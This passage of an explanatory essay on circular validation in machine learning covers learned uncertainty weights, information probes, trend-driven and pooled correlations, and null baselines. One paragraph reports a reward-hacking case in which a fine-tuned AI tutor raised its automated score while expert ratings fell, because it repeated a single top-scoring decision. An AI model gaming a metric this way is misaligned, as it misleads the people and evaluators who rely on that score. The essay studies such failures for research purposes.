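# Circular validation in machine-learning research and how to choose independent validators

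## What circular validation is and why agreement can carry no evidence

Circular validation is the mistake of treating agreement between two quantities as evidence that one of them measures what it should, when the way they were produced would have made them agree even if that measurement were wrong. Machine learning is prone to this mistake because one round of training shapes nearly everything a researcher can later measure in a model, including the quantity used as the check.

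When a network is trained both to label the objects in a street photograph and to estimate their distance, its designers have to decide how much each task should count. Uncertainty weighting, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced in 2018, learns one extra number per task, σ (sigma), during training and gives tasks with a large σ less weight. The usual interpretation, repeated in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), is that σ reflects uncertainty inherent to the task. A researcher might plot σ against the error on each task, find a correlation of 0.99, and present the plot as proof that σ measures how hard a task is. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) derives the value that training pushes σ towards, which is the error itself for one common type of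 error and the square root of the error for another. The correlation would therefore appear whether or not σ had anything to do with difficulty.

### The terms

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a number called the training objective, or loss, which usually sums up the model's errors over a set of examples. A researcher may then compute another quantity from the trained model and offer it as a measurement of something. This quantity is a diagnostic, and what it is meant to measure is the target property. In the street-scene case, σ is the diagnostic and task difficulty is the target property. A validator is a second measurement used to judge whether the diagnostic tracks the target property. The researcher with the plot used the loss as the validator.

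Researchers often report agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together exactly along a line. Held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of training and model selection so they can estimate how well a model performs on new cases. Ground truth is the correct answer, known because somebody built it into the data or measured it separately. A null baseline is a model or tool known to lack the target property, which researchers score the same way for comparison.

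In lecture slides on machine learning, Riezler and Hagmann use the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury. Agreement with other instruments is not part of the definition. It may result from validity, but it can also have other causes.

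### The rule

Agreement supports a diagnostic only as far as it would have been less likely had the diagnostic been invalid. In odds form this is Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement if valid) / P(agreement if invalid)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1 that the diagnostic is valid. If training makes agreement 99% likely whether or not the diagnostic is valid, the ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, and agreement leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If instead a valid diagnostic passes some test with probability 0.8 and an invalid one with probability 0.1, the ratio is 8, and a pass moves the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. A sceptic who started at 1 to 9 would end at 8 to 9. The second test is the one worth running, even though a valid diagnostic fails it one time in five.

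The size of a correlation is a poor guide to how much evidence it provides. A correlation of 0.99 provides no evidence that a diagnostic is valid if an invalid one would also have shown it, while a correlation of 0.6 may provide considerable evidence if an invalid one would have come in near zero. Adding more circular checks doesn't help, because each agreement multiplies the odds of validity by one. A partly circular check can provide strong evidence against a diagnostic but little evidence for it. For example, if agreement has probability 0.99 for a valid diagnostic and 0.90 for an invalid one, a pass moves even odds of validity only to 1.1 to 1, whereas a failure (0.01 against 0.10) moves them to 1 to 10.

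Philosophers of statistics disagree about how far such comparisons go. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states and rejects the law that data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if they are more probable under A than under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as the view that statisticians should make only comparisons of this kind. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets a stronger requirement, called severity, under which a claim must pass a test that would probably have revealed its flaws if it had any. Circular agreement provides no evidence for a claim on either account.

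Mayo's worry about cherry picking matters in practice, though. Suppose a researcher tries ten unrelated validators, each of which an invalid diagnostic passes with probability 0.1, and reports only one that the diagnostic passed. An invalid diagnostic passes at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the apparent likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 is really about 1.5 to 1. The denominator has to account for every validator the researcher tried, including the unreported failures.

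Researchers seldom know that bottom number, but a null baseline can estimate it. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which returned brain regions predictive of the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise on BERT, a language model, with its parameters set at random. Although this network had learned nothing, a simple classifier trained on its internal states for 300 film-review sentences could tell positive from negative with nontrivial accuracy, even on sentences the classifier had not been trained on. Anyone citing such accuracy as evidence that a trained BERT has learned about sentiment should first subtract the accuracy obtained from the random one. This takes little work. If a trained network beats all 20 randomised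 ones, the p-value (the chance of that happening if the trained network were no different from the rest) is 1/21, just under 5%.

A suitable null for σ is a dataset with no noise, rather than a randomised network, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues tried one. They trained a small network on functions with known amounts of added noise, so they knew the true inherent uncertainty. On an easy function, σ settled near the true noise level, as the method's inventors had said it would. On a harder function with no noise, σ was 0.82 after training on a hundred data points and still 0.17 with the largest dataset. It reflected the network's failure to fit the function, which the loss also measures. Failure to fit may be a kind of difficulty, but if that is what σ measures, it adds no information beyond the loss, which the researcher already had.

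Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a model's inner workings be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could in principle prove them wrong. Circular validation is hard to judge by this standard because the claim does pass a test, but one it was likely to pass even if it were false.

### Overfitting, leakage, reward hacking and plain error

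A model overfits when its parameters fit quirks of the training examples. Kirchdorfer and colleagues observed this with uncertainty weighting on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Within 20 passes through the data, the method put 0.14 of the total weight on the attribute "wearing hat", compared with 0.025 under an equal split. Many such heavily weighted attributes had a far lower loss on training photographs than on test photographs. Held-out data make overfitting detectable because they reveal this gap. Circular agreement often produces no such gap, so it can persist on held-out data, as it did when the random BERT succeeded on held-out sentences.

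Data leakage means that information from the test has got into training. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes one form, in which the same people appear in both the training and the test set and accuracy is unusually high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields, and the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The gesture test can be fixed by putting each person in only one of the two sets, but no new split of the data would fix the plot of σ against the loss.

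A closer relative of circular validation, which borders on leakage, occurs when a model's inputs include the measurements that define the answer. Hagmann and Riezler (2021) studied such models in *False perfection in machine prediction*, with sepsis as their medical example. The consensus definition of sepsis requires an infection followed by a rise of at least two points in a score that uses fixed thresholds to convert measurements of six organ systems into points. The liver part, for instance, goes from 0 to 1 when bilirubin in the blood passes 1.2 and reaches 4 above 11.9. A model that receives bilirubin as an input and has to predict the liver score only needs to rediscover these thresholds. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, showed that such models are perfect on test data built the same way and fail badly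 where the defining measurements are missing. The circularity here is in a model's predictions, while in circular validation it is in a researcher's check on a diagnostic, but in both cases a definition guarantees the good result.

In reward hacking, an instance of Goodhart's law, a measure may have been good at first, but optimisation makes it a poor guide to what it was meant to measure. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, scored an AI tutor on how well each of its teaching decisions suited the learner, then fine-tuned a model to correct the lowest-scoring cases. On those cases the score rose from +0.05 to +0.42. Ratings by 31 trained educators, who judged the outputs blind, fell from 4.46 to 3.03, because the tuned model had come to repeat the single best-scoring decision. In circular validation, by contrast, a diagnostic can be worthless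 from the start, without anyone optimising it, and still agree closely with its validator.

Random measurement error, such as a thermometer reading half a degree high one day and half a degree low the next, lowers correlations and shrinks when repeated readings are averaged. Circularity instead raises correlations, and averaging only makes the uninformative agreement look more stable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a related distinction between estimation error, such as variation between training runs, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about.

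*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) uses "circularity" for a different problem, in which benchmarks gradually redefine the ability they test until a whole field takes a good score to be the ability. In circular validation, the definition of the target property stays the same, but the check fails to measure it.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Researchers often treat evidence that the optimiser worked as evidence that the diagnostic measures what they say it measures, but these are separate claims.

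For example, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to score higher on particular metrics of chain-of-thought faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what actually drives its answers. One training method raised the metric it targeted in 29 of 30 configurations. This is good evidence about the training method but hardly any evidence that the reasoning became more faithful, because training on the metric would probably have raised it even if it measured something else.

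Sometimes an external score shows that an optimiser kept raising its internal score after that score had stopped being a guide to external performance. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop that repeatedly retrained a language model with 30 billion parameters and kept changes that raised an internal development score. In later rounds, that score reached record highs of 0.93 to 0.94, and performance on equations, long stuck near 0.65, rose as high as 0.82. The external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The paper concludes that the internal score became unreliable beyond a certain level, not that it was useless. That seems right, because the score had been helpful in the early rounds.

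There may also be no outside standard to check against. The system in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) writes exam questions in a loop that optimises against a single AI judge, which also defines quality. Independent judges agreed only weakly with that judge's accept-or-reject decisions, with a kappa of about 0.13 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed with one another no better, so the result does not show that the original judge in particular is wrong. The system's headline acceptance rate therefore measures how often that judge accepts questions, and nobody can yet read it as the share of questions that are good.

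### Routes to circular agreement

Agreement of this empty kind can arise in several ways:

- The training objective can fix a learned quantity as a function of the loss, a case of what statisticians call mathematical coupling.
- Two quantities can drift together because training goes on, or because of which models a researcher chose to compare.
- A researcher can select a result and test it on the same data, which neuroscientists call double dipping.
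- A tool built to reconstruct a model's internal activity can earn its marks for reconstructing it.
- A search through possible explanations can maximise the very score that afterwards certifies the winner.
- Training can shape an explanation and the test of that explanation together.
- Developers can tune a system on one metric and report a close relative of it, a practice known as metric interference.
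- A second model that serves as a check can share data, and therefore mistakes, with the model it checks.

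## Learned quantities that equal the loss by algebra

Some diagnostics agree with the loss because the loss is inside them. This is mathematical coupling, a term that goes back to a 1981 paper by the surgeon Joseph Archie. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, defines it as what happens when one variable contains the whole or part of another, directly or indirectly, and somebody then correlates the two. The definition allows four cases, all of which turn up in machine learning:

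- Direct and whole: a researcher plots a network's total loss against its loss on one task, which is a term of the total.
- Direct and partial: two benchmark averages have some of their questions in common.
- Indirect and whole: training sets a parameter to a function of the loss, although no line of code copies the loss into it.
- Indirect and partial: training fits a parameter to the combined error on several tasks, and a researcher compares it with the error on one of them.

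### Parts, wholes and the wrong zero

Let X be a loss that varies from model to model, and let Z be anything unrelated to it. The covariance of X with X + Z is just the variance of X, since Z contributes nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations (sd) gives

corr(X, X + Z) = sd(X) / √(var(X) + var(Z))

When a diagnostic is the loss X plus uncorrelated noise Z, its correlation with the loss depends on how much Z varies relative to X. If Z and X have the same standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the standard deviation of Z is a fifth of that of X, the correlation is 1/√1.04, or 0.98, and the slight scatter would make the plot look like an empirical finding.

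Zero is then the wrong baseline for a correlation, and using it can reverse a conclusion. Tu reanalysed 47 dental lesions treated by surgery. The correlation between the depth of the gum pocket before treatment and the percentage by which it shrank was 0.354, significantly above zero (p = 0.015), which suggests that deep pockets responded better. But initial depth enters both variables. If percentage shrinkage had nothing to do with initial depth, the expected correlation would be √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between depths before and after treatment. Here r was 0.207, so the expected value was 0.63. The observed 0.354 is significantly below that, so after allowing for the coupling, deep pockets shrank by a smaller percentage. In a second dataset of immune-cell counts in 100 people with HIV, the expected correlation was 0.51 and the observed one was 0.71, so a real association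 remained after the same allowance.

Stroke researchers have long argued over the same arithmetic. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the critics' standard demonstration, in which X and Y are unrelated random variables, yet the correlation between X and Y − X is about −0.71. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* discusses an old remedy, Oldham's method, which correlates the sum of the two measurements with their difference. The covariance of X + Y with X − Y is var(X) − var(Y), so this correlation is zero whenever the two measurements have equal variance, however strongly they are related.

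Such corrections work only if the diagnostic contains something besides the shared component. When Z is zero, coupling alone gives an expected correlation of 1, which no result could exceed.

### Uncertainty weights

The learned task weights from the street-scene example are a case of this kind. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, the preprint of the 2018 method, assumed that each label equals the network's prediction plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. Write L for a task's mean squared error. Taking minus the logarithm of the labels' probability under this assumption, and dropping a constant, gives the task's contribution to the training objective:

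L/(2σ²) + log σ

A large σ shrinks the first term and raises the second. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to σ is zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L

Kirchdorfer and colleagues give this derivation. If the losses on three tasks are 0.04, 0.25 and 1.00, then σ is 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The correlation between σ² and the loss is exactly 1. The correlation between σ and the loss is 0.985, only because σ is the square root of the loss and so not linear in it. Both σ and the loss rank the tasks in the same order.

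The derivation doesn't depend on the inputs, so the result holds even when the inputs and labels are unrelated. Suppose the labels are shuffled within each task, so that every photograph is paired with another photograph's depth. A network that cannot memorise the shuffled labels does best by predicting their average, and its loss rises to their variance. If the variances for three tasks are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, σ² settles at those values and still correlates perfectly with the loss. σ therefore ranks the tasks even though all three are now equally impossible. A network large enough to memorise the shuffled labels drives both the loss and σ towards zero, so σ is smallest where the labels are pure noise.

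The reading of σ as noise is not baseless. Mean squared error splits into two parts:

L = variance of the label noise + mean squared gap between the network's predictions and the best possible ones

When the network's own error is zero, σ is the noise level, as intended. In a real network that error is seldom zero, and σ cannot separate it from the noise. The method therefore automatically gives less weight to tasks with noisy annotations, which the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) counts as an advantage, but also to tasks with flawless annotations that the network has not yet learned.

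The original experiments offer some evidence of this. After 500 steps of training the final street-scene model, Kendall and colleagues recorded σ² values of 0.60 for labelling each pixel's class, 13.5 for depth and 62.5 for separating individual objects. By the end of training, these had fallen to 0.075, 3.25 and 20.4. The paper attributes the fall to the model getting better at the tasks, which reduces the error and the uncertainty. Label noise, however, is a property of the dataset and doesn't change during training. A defender can fairly reply that only the final value counts as the estimate, but then somebody has to show that the remaining error is noise.

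The formula also changes with the type of loss. For mean absolute error (the L1 loss), the contribution is L/σ + log σ, and setting the derivative to zero gives σ = L. For classification with cross-entropy, the usual approximation is L/σ² + log σ, which gives σ² = 2L. A loss of 0.25 therefore gives a σ of 0.5 for squared error, 0.25 for absolute error and 0.71 for cross-entropy. Kendall and colleagues trained their pixel labels with cross-entropy and the other two tasks with absolute error, so differences in σ between the tasks partly reflect the different formulas.

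The learned σ also depends on the units of measurement. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every error by 100, and σ with it. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) show in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* that when σ is at its optimum, the change of units cancels out and does not affect the network's training. This scaling is useful for weighting tasks but is a serious defect in a measure of difficulty, because depth is no harder to estimate in centimetres than in metres.

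Researchers still read σ as a diagnostic. Hikal, Becker and Gipp (2026), in *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, trained models to rate text on valence (how positive it is) and arousal (how intense), and offered the learned σ² as a "zero-cost diagnostic" of, among other things, how hard each rating is in each language. Arousal was harder in all 15 of their datasets as measured by correlation with human ratings, which averaged 0.55 for arousal and 0.84 for valence. Yet in English and Nigerian Pidgin, valence had the larger σ² (0.91 against 0.42 in one run). A possible reason is that σ² matches the squared error, which depends on how widely the labels spread, whereas correlation does not. If valence ratings have a variance of 3 and the model accounts for 70% of it, the remaining squared error is 0.9. If arousal ratings have a variance of 0.6 and the model accounts for only 30% of it, the remaining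 error is 0.42, so arousal gets the smaller σ² even though it is harder to predict.

### Why σ lags behind the loss

In practice σ rarely equals the current loss exactly, because training moves it in small steps along with the network's other parameters. Implementations usually learn log σ², and for squared error the slope of the objective in that variable is

½(1 − L/σ²)

When σ² is far above L, this slope is close to ½ and can never exceed it. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, log σ² can then fall by at most 0.0005 per step, so a hundredfold fall in σ² takes at least 9,200 steps. When σ² is below L, the slope gets steeper as the gap grows, so the correction is quick. Losses mostly fall during training, so σ² tends to be above L, where it adjusts slowly.

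How long σ takes to settle depends on the set-up. Kendall and colleagues found that it settled within about 100 steps from widely different starting values, in a network that needed more than 30,000 steps to train. Kirchdorfer and colleagues started σ from two different values on a dataset of indoor scenes, and the two runs took roughly 100 of 400 passes through the data to converge, a delay they call update inertia. If a researcher plots σ² against the loss partway through such a run, the points will scatter around a line, mostly because σ² still reflects earlier values of the loss. The researcher may mistake this scatter for a sign that the two quantities are separate measurements.

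Kirchdorfer and colleagues also tried replacing the learned parameter by weighting each task by the inverse of its current loss. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, this did better than learned uncertainty weights in four and worse in three. If σ had contained useful information about the tasks beyond their losses, replacing it with the loss should have hurt performance more than it did.

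### Information estimates

A second family of diagnostics measures how much information a network's internal representation (the numbers it computes from an input) carries about the correct label. The standard quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(Y|Z) is what remains once Z is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly for a large network, so researchers train a classifier to predict Y from Z and use its cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. This loss equals H(Y|Z) plus a penalty, never negative, for the classifier's probabilities being wrong. Hence

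I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

As *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, the bound gets tighter as the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones.

With ten equally common classes, the label entropy H(Y) is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A classifier with a loss of 0.30 therefore gives an estimate of 2.30 − 0.30 = 2.00 nats of information about the labels. Losses of 0.60 and 1.20 give 1.70 and 1.10 nats. Across these models, the correlation between estimated information and loss is exactly −1 because each estimate is 2.30 minus the loss, so the correlation is not evidence that networks perform better when their representations hold more information about the labels.

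The estimate can also be badly wrong without changing that correlation. For example, a representation may encode the class perfectly but feed a classifier whose output labels are shifted by one place, so that it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The loss is then 4.61 nats and the estimate is −2.30 nats, although the representation holds the full 2.30. Some estimators use the training objective itself as the estimate. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes one that trains a network until its loss settles and uses the settled value as the information estimate.

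The bound can still be useful. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) uses the same subtraction with a separately trained decoder and its loss on test data, and much of what it measures lies outside the original network's objective. One experiment trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object, but only to predict whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about the odd-or-even label rose towards its maximum of 1 bit, which is close to restating that training worked. Information about the ten individual classes rose early in training and then fell around the hundredth pass through the data. The network's loss had no term for the ten classes, so this rise and fall did not follow from the algebra.

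### Weight decay

Weight decay is a common addition to the training objective that penalises large parameters. For a matrix of parameters W it adds (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has reached a point where the slope of the whole objective in W is zero, then λW plus the gradient of the loss is zero. Multiplying through by W gives

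λ‖W‖² = −⟨W, gradient of the loss⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove a fuller version that fixes the whole matrix WᵀW. They checked it on five-layer networks trained on two standard image datasets, where the two sides of the equation were highly correlated by the end of training.

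A researcher who found that the squared norm tracked some gradient-based score would have to allow for this constraint, but it is weaker than σ² = L. It requires the network's own parameters to have stopped moving, whereas fitting σ is an easy one-number problem, so σ can follow the loss while the other parameters are still changing. More importantly, the constraint involves the gradient of the loss and doesn't directly determine the loss's value. For example, with a single parameter w, a loss of ½a(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1, training ends at w = 0.91 when a = 1 and at w = 0.09 when a = 0.01. The loss is 0.0041 in both cases, but the squared norms are 0.83 and 0.0083. A correlation between norm and loss across models would therefore be an empirical result, though it could still come from a shared trend over training.

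### Agreement as a check on the code

An identity that must hold is a good way to check an implementation. For squared error, σ² divided by the task's training loss should be close to 1 at the end of training. A ratio of 2 suggests that the code has dropped the factor of ½. This mistake does happen, as Kirchdorfer and colleagues note that several implementations use one formula for every type of loss. A ratio equal to the number of pixels suggests that one part of the code sums the errors while another averages them. A ratio that is still drifting means that σ has not converged. An information estimate above H(Y) also means there is a bug, because cross-entropy on discrete labels cannot be negative.

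Failures of the identity can therefore be more informative than successes, and the sentiment models may be an example. Hikal and colleagues trained separate models for English and Nigerian Pidgin, but report that σ² for the two languages agreed to within 0.001 in each of three runs. They attribute this to the languages being related. If σ² had reached its optimum, the valence and arousal values should add up to the model's total squared error in training. They add up to 1.33 for both languages. On development data, the total squared error of the averaged predictions was about 1.18 for English and 0.39 for Pidgin. The comparison is rough because development error is not training loss, but two datasets with such different errors are unlikely to produce training losses equal to three decimal places.

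Alternatively, the English and Pidgin models may well have started with identical values of σ² that changed little during training. The starting values were random draws between 0.2 and 1.0, but both models used the same pretrained network and random seeds. One fact counts against this explanation: the team gave σ a learning rate about 2,500 times that of the rest of the network so that it would adapt quickly. Printing σ² before the first training step would quickly settle the question.

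### Testing whether σ measures noise

To find out whether σ measures label noise, a researcher needs a value for the noise that does not come from the model's errors. One way to get it is to generate data with a known noise level, as Kirchdorfer and colleagues did in the experiment where σ stayed well above zero on noiseless data. Their results with noise added to the same function also count against interpreting σ as label noise. With 100 data points, σ was between 0.81 and 0.82 whether the true noise level was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. With ten million points, it was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.33 at those levels, so it rose with the noise but still overstated it.

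Adding noise to the labels raises the loss, and σ follows the loss by algebra, so a rise in σ after noise is added does not show that σ measures noise. A more informative test also varies the difficulty of the function or the size of the network while holding the noise fixed. A measure of noise should stay constant under these changes, but in these experiments σ changed.

The noise level in real data is unknown, but it can be estimated by having two people rate the same items without seeing each other's answers. If their errors are independent and equally large, half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates the noise variance of a single rating. For example, an average squared difference of 0.50 gives a noise variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. If a model trained on single ratings has a σ of 0.9, its σ² is 0.81, and about 0.56 of that is something other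 than annotator noise. If the training labels are averages over five raters, σ² should be compared with a noise variance of 0.05.

The noise estimate from annotator disagreement does not use the model's loss, so a σ that measured only the network's failure to learn would have no particular reason to agree with it. The estimate may be too low, because annotators can share a misunderstanding of the instructions that does not show up in their disagreement. Testing whether σ orders tasks by noise also requires more than a handful of tasks, since with three tasks a random ordering would match the annotators' one time in six.

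## Correlations created by training time and by the choice of models

Two quantities can agree closely even when neither contains the other, because training moves them both. Suppose a researcher saves a network's parameters at five points during training (each saved copy is a checkpoint) and records the loss and a diagnostic at each one:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
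| Loss | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Diagnostic | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 22 |

The loss and the diagnostic correlate at −0.95, but this is not evidence of a link between them, because it comes almost entirely from one going down while the other goes up. From one checkpoint to the next, the loss changes by −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 and the diagnostic by 2, 4, 4 and 2. These changes correlate at +0.17. If the diagnostic responded to whatever was lowering the loss, it should rise most where the loss falls fastest, which would make this second correlation negative. Four changes are too few to rule out such a link, however, since the usual 95% interval around +0.17 runs from about −0.95 to +0.97.

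The checkpoint's number is a good null baseline. Here, the checkpoint numbers 1 to 5 correlate with the loss at −0.96, slightly more strongly than the diagnostic does. Many diagnostics drift during training, including the error scores of sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild another network's internal activity), which fall as the autoencoder trains.

### Why trends correlate

Let two quantities drift by b and d per checkpoint, and give each its own unrelated noise, with standard deviations s and u. Over n evenly spaced checkpoints, the variance of the checkpoint number is V = (n² − 1)/12, and the correlation is about

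bdV / √((b²V + s²)(d²V + u²))

If the noise in each quantity is as large as its drift from one checkpoint to the next, this simplifies to V/(V + 1), which is 0.67 for 5 checkpoints, 0.89 for 10 and 0.97 for 20. A longer run therefore produces a higher correlation without providing more evidence that the two quantities are connected.

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1926, when Udny Yule pointed out that the death rate in England and Wales correlated at 0.95 with the share of marriages held in the Church of England, because both had been falling for decades. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, with no built-in trend. A standard significance test found a relation in about three-quarters of the pairs.

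The test failed because it assumes independent observations. Checkpoints of one run are not independent either, since each starts from the parameters of the one before. For series without a trend, a common approximation for the effective number of independent observations is n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the correlations of each series with its own previous value. If both are 0.9, a hundred checkpoints are equivalent to about ten independent observations.

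### Pools of different models

Comparing finished networks instead of checkpoints from the same run avoids the correlations that a shared run creates, but it introduces other common causes. Researchers who study generalisation have dealt with these causes the longest. They usually try to predict the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, and they have proposed dozens of diagnostics for it.

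Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 of these diagnostics on over 10,000 image classifiers. They varied seven hyperparameters, settings such as depth or learning rate that a researcher fixes before training. They warned that a hyperparameter could change both the diagnostic and the generalization gap even if the diagnostic had no effect on the gap.

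They illustrated this with an imaginary diagnostic that captures a network's depth perfectly but orders networks of equal depth at random. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of model pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The diagnostic would score 0.362 across the whole pool, but only 0.11 when τ was computed within small groups of models that differed in only one hyperparameter and then averaged.

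Real diagnostics had similar problems. One based on spectral norms (how far each layer can stretch its input) should in theory be small when the gap is small, but its pooled τ was −0.537. Most of its predictive power came from its correlation with depth. Even the most successful diagnostic, a measure of how little the parameters can move before errors appear, scored 0.824 on the depth comparisons, below the 0.909 achieved by ranking the networks by depth alone.

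### When pooling reverses the sign

A correlation across pooled groups can have the opposite sign to the correlation within every group, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three shallow networks have diagnostic values of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 62%, 61% and 60%, while three deep ones have values of 5, 6 and 7 and accuracies of 82%, 81% and 80%. The correlation is −1 within each depth and +0.89 across all six networks.

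Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in about 150 networks released for a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. They compared a spectral-norm diagnostic with their own, Alpha, which describes the shape of the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how strongly the layer acts in different directions). In theory, better networks should have smaller values of both. In one of the contest's two tasks, the spectral norm increased as test accuracy increased among networks of the same depth, contrary to theory, but decreased when they pooled all depths. Alpha decreased with higher test accuracy within each depth, as theory predicts, but increased in the pool. They attributed a possible exception at one depth to overtraining.

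Looking only at the pooled results would therefore have led to the wrong diagnostic for comparing networks of equal depth. The reversal disappeared when Martin and Mahoney used an earlier metric that combines the two. That is encouraging, but they had helped develop that metric and worked out why it succeeds on these same networks, so a new collection of networks would be a stronger test.

Averaging over groups can hide failures too. If a diagnostic ranks models perfectly in nine groups and exactly backwards in the tenth, its average τ is still 0.8. According to Martin and Mahoney, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) argues that scores like Jiang's can obscure where a diagnostic fails, and that diagnostics should be judged by how robust they are across conditions.

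More recent work still reports high pooled correlations. *Flatness After All?* (2025) trained three kinds of network on three image datasets and reports a τ of 0.84 between the gap and a diagnostic that roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably around the trained parameters. It also computed correlations in a moving window covering half the data points, which is a useful check on whether the result depends on the extremes. However, the networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 images, and the amount of training data usually has a large effect on the gap. The natural baseline for the 0.84 is therefore the τ between the gap and training-set size alone.

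### Leaving out poorly trained models

Including or excluding a few undertrained networks can change which diagnostic looks better. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, compared two diagnostics that both train several networks on the same data with different random seeds. Disagreement is how often the networks choose different classes, while inconsistency measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. Networks near the start of training are inconsistent merely because their starting parameters are random, so the main analysis left out those with very high training loss. An appendix repeats the comparison with no cut-off and with one twice as strict:

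| Networks kept | CIFAR-100: disagreement's score for predicting the gap, relative to inconsistency's | ImageNet: τ of disagreement with the gap | ImageNet: τ of inconsistency with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Training loss below the usual cut-off | 55% | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Training loss below half that cut-off | 70% | 0.80 | +0.13 |

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. The scores in the first column control for up to two hyperparameters at a time. Disagreement looks like a poor predictor of the gap when every network is included, but a reasonably good one under the strictest cut-off. Johnson and Zhang have reason to expect this, because the two diagnostics should behave alike when networks are confident, and networks with a high training loss mostly are not.

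The last column changes sign, although the average within hyperparameter groups was positive in all three rows (0.20, 0.21 and 0.31). Training time probably accounts for much of this. In one ImageNet series, longer training raised inconsistency and, for most of the series, lowered test error. Mixing networks from different stages of training would therefore lower the pooled correlation.

The right pool depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher choosing among well-trained networks needs the result from the strict pool, and one monitoring early training needs the result from the full pool. Researchers should choose the cut-off to suit that purpose, preferably before anyone has seen the correlations.

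### When the loss is a good guide

A diagnostic that overlaps with the loss can still be useful. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-Off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited gradient conflict, a popular diagnostic for models that both interpret and generate images. A task's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise its loss fastest. Two tasks conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, and several recent designs try to reduce this conflict to improve the trade-off between interpreting and generating images.

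The audit trained small networks to draw a 5-by-5 grid of colours from a description and to answer questions about such grids, with every parameter shared between the tasks. Its 63 runs covered seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds. The outcome was the average of the two tasks' accuracies on held-out examples.

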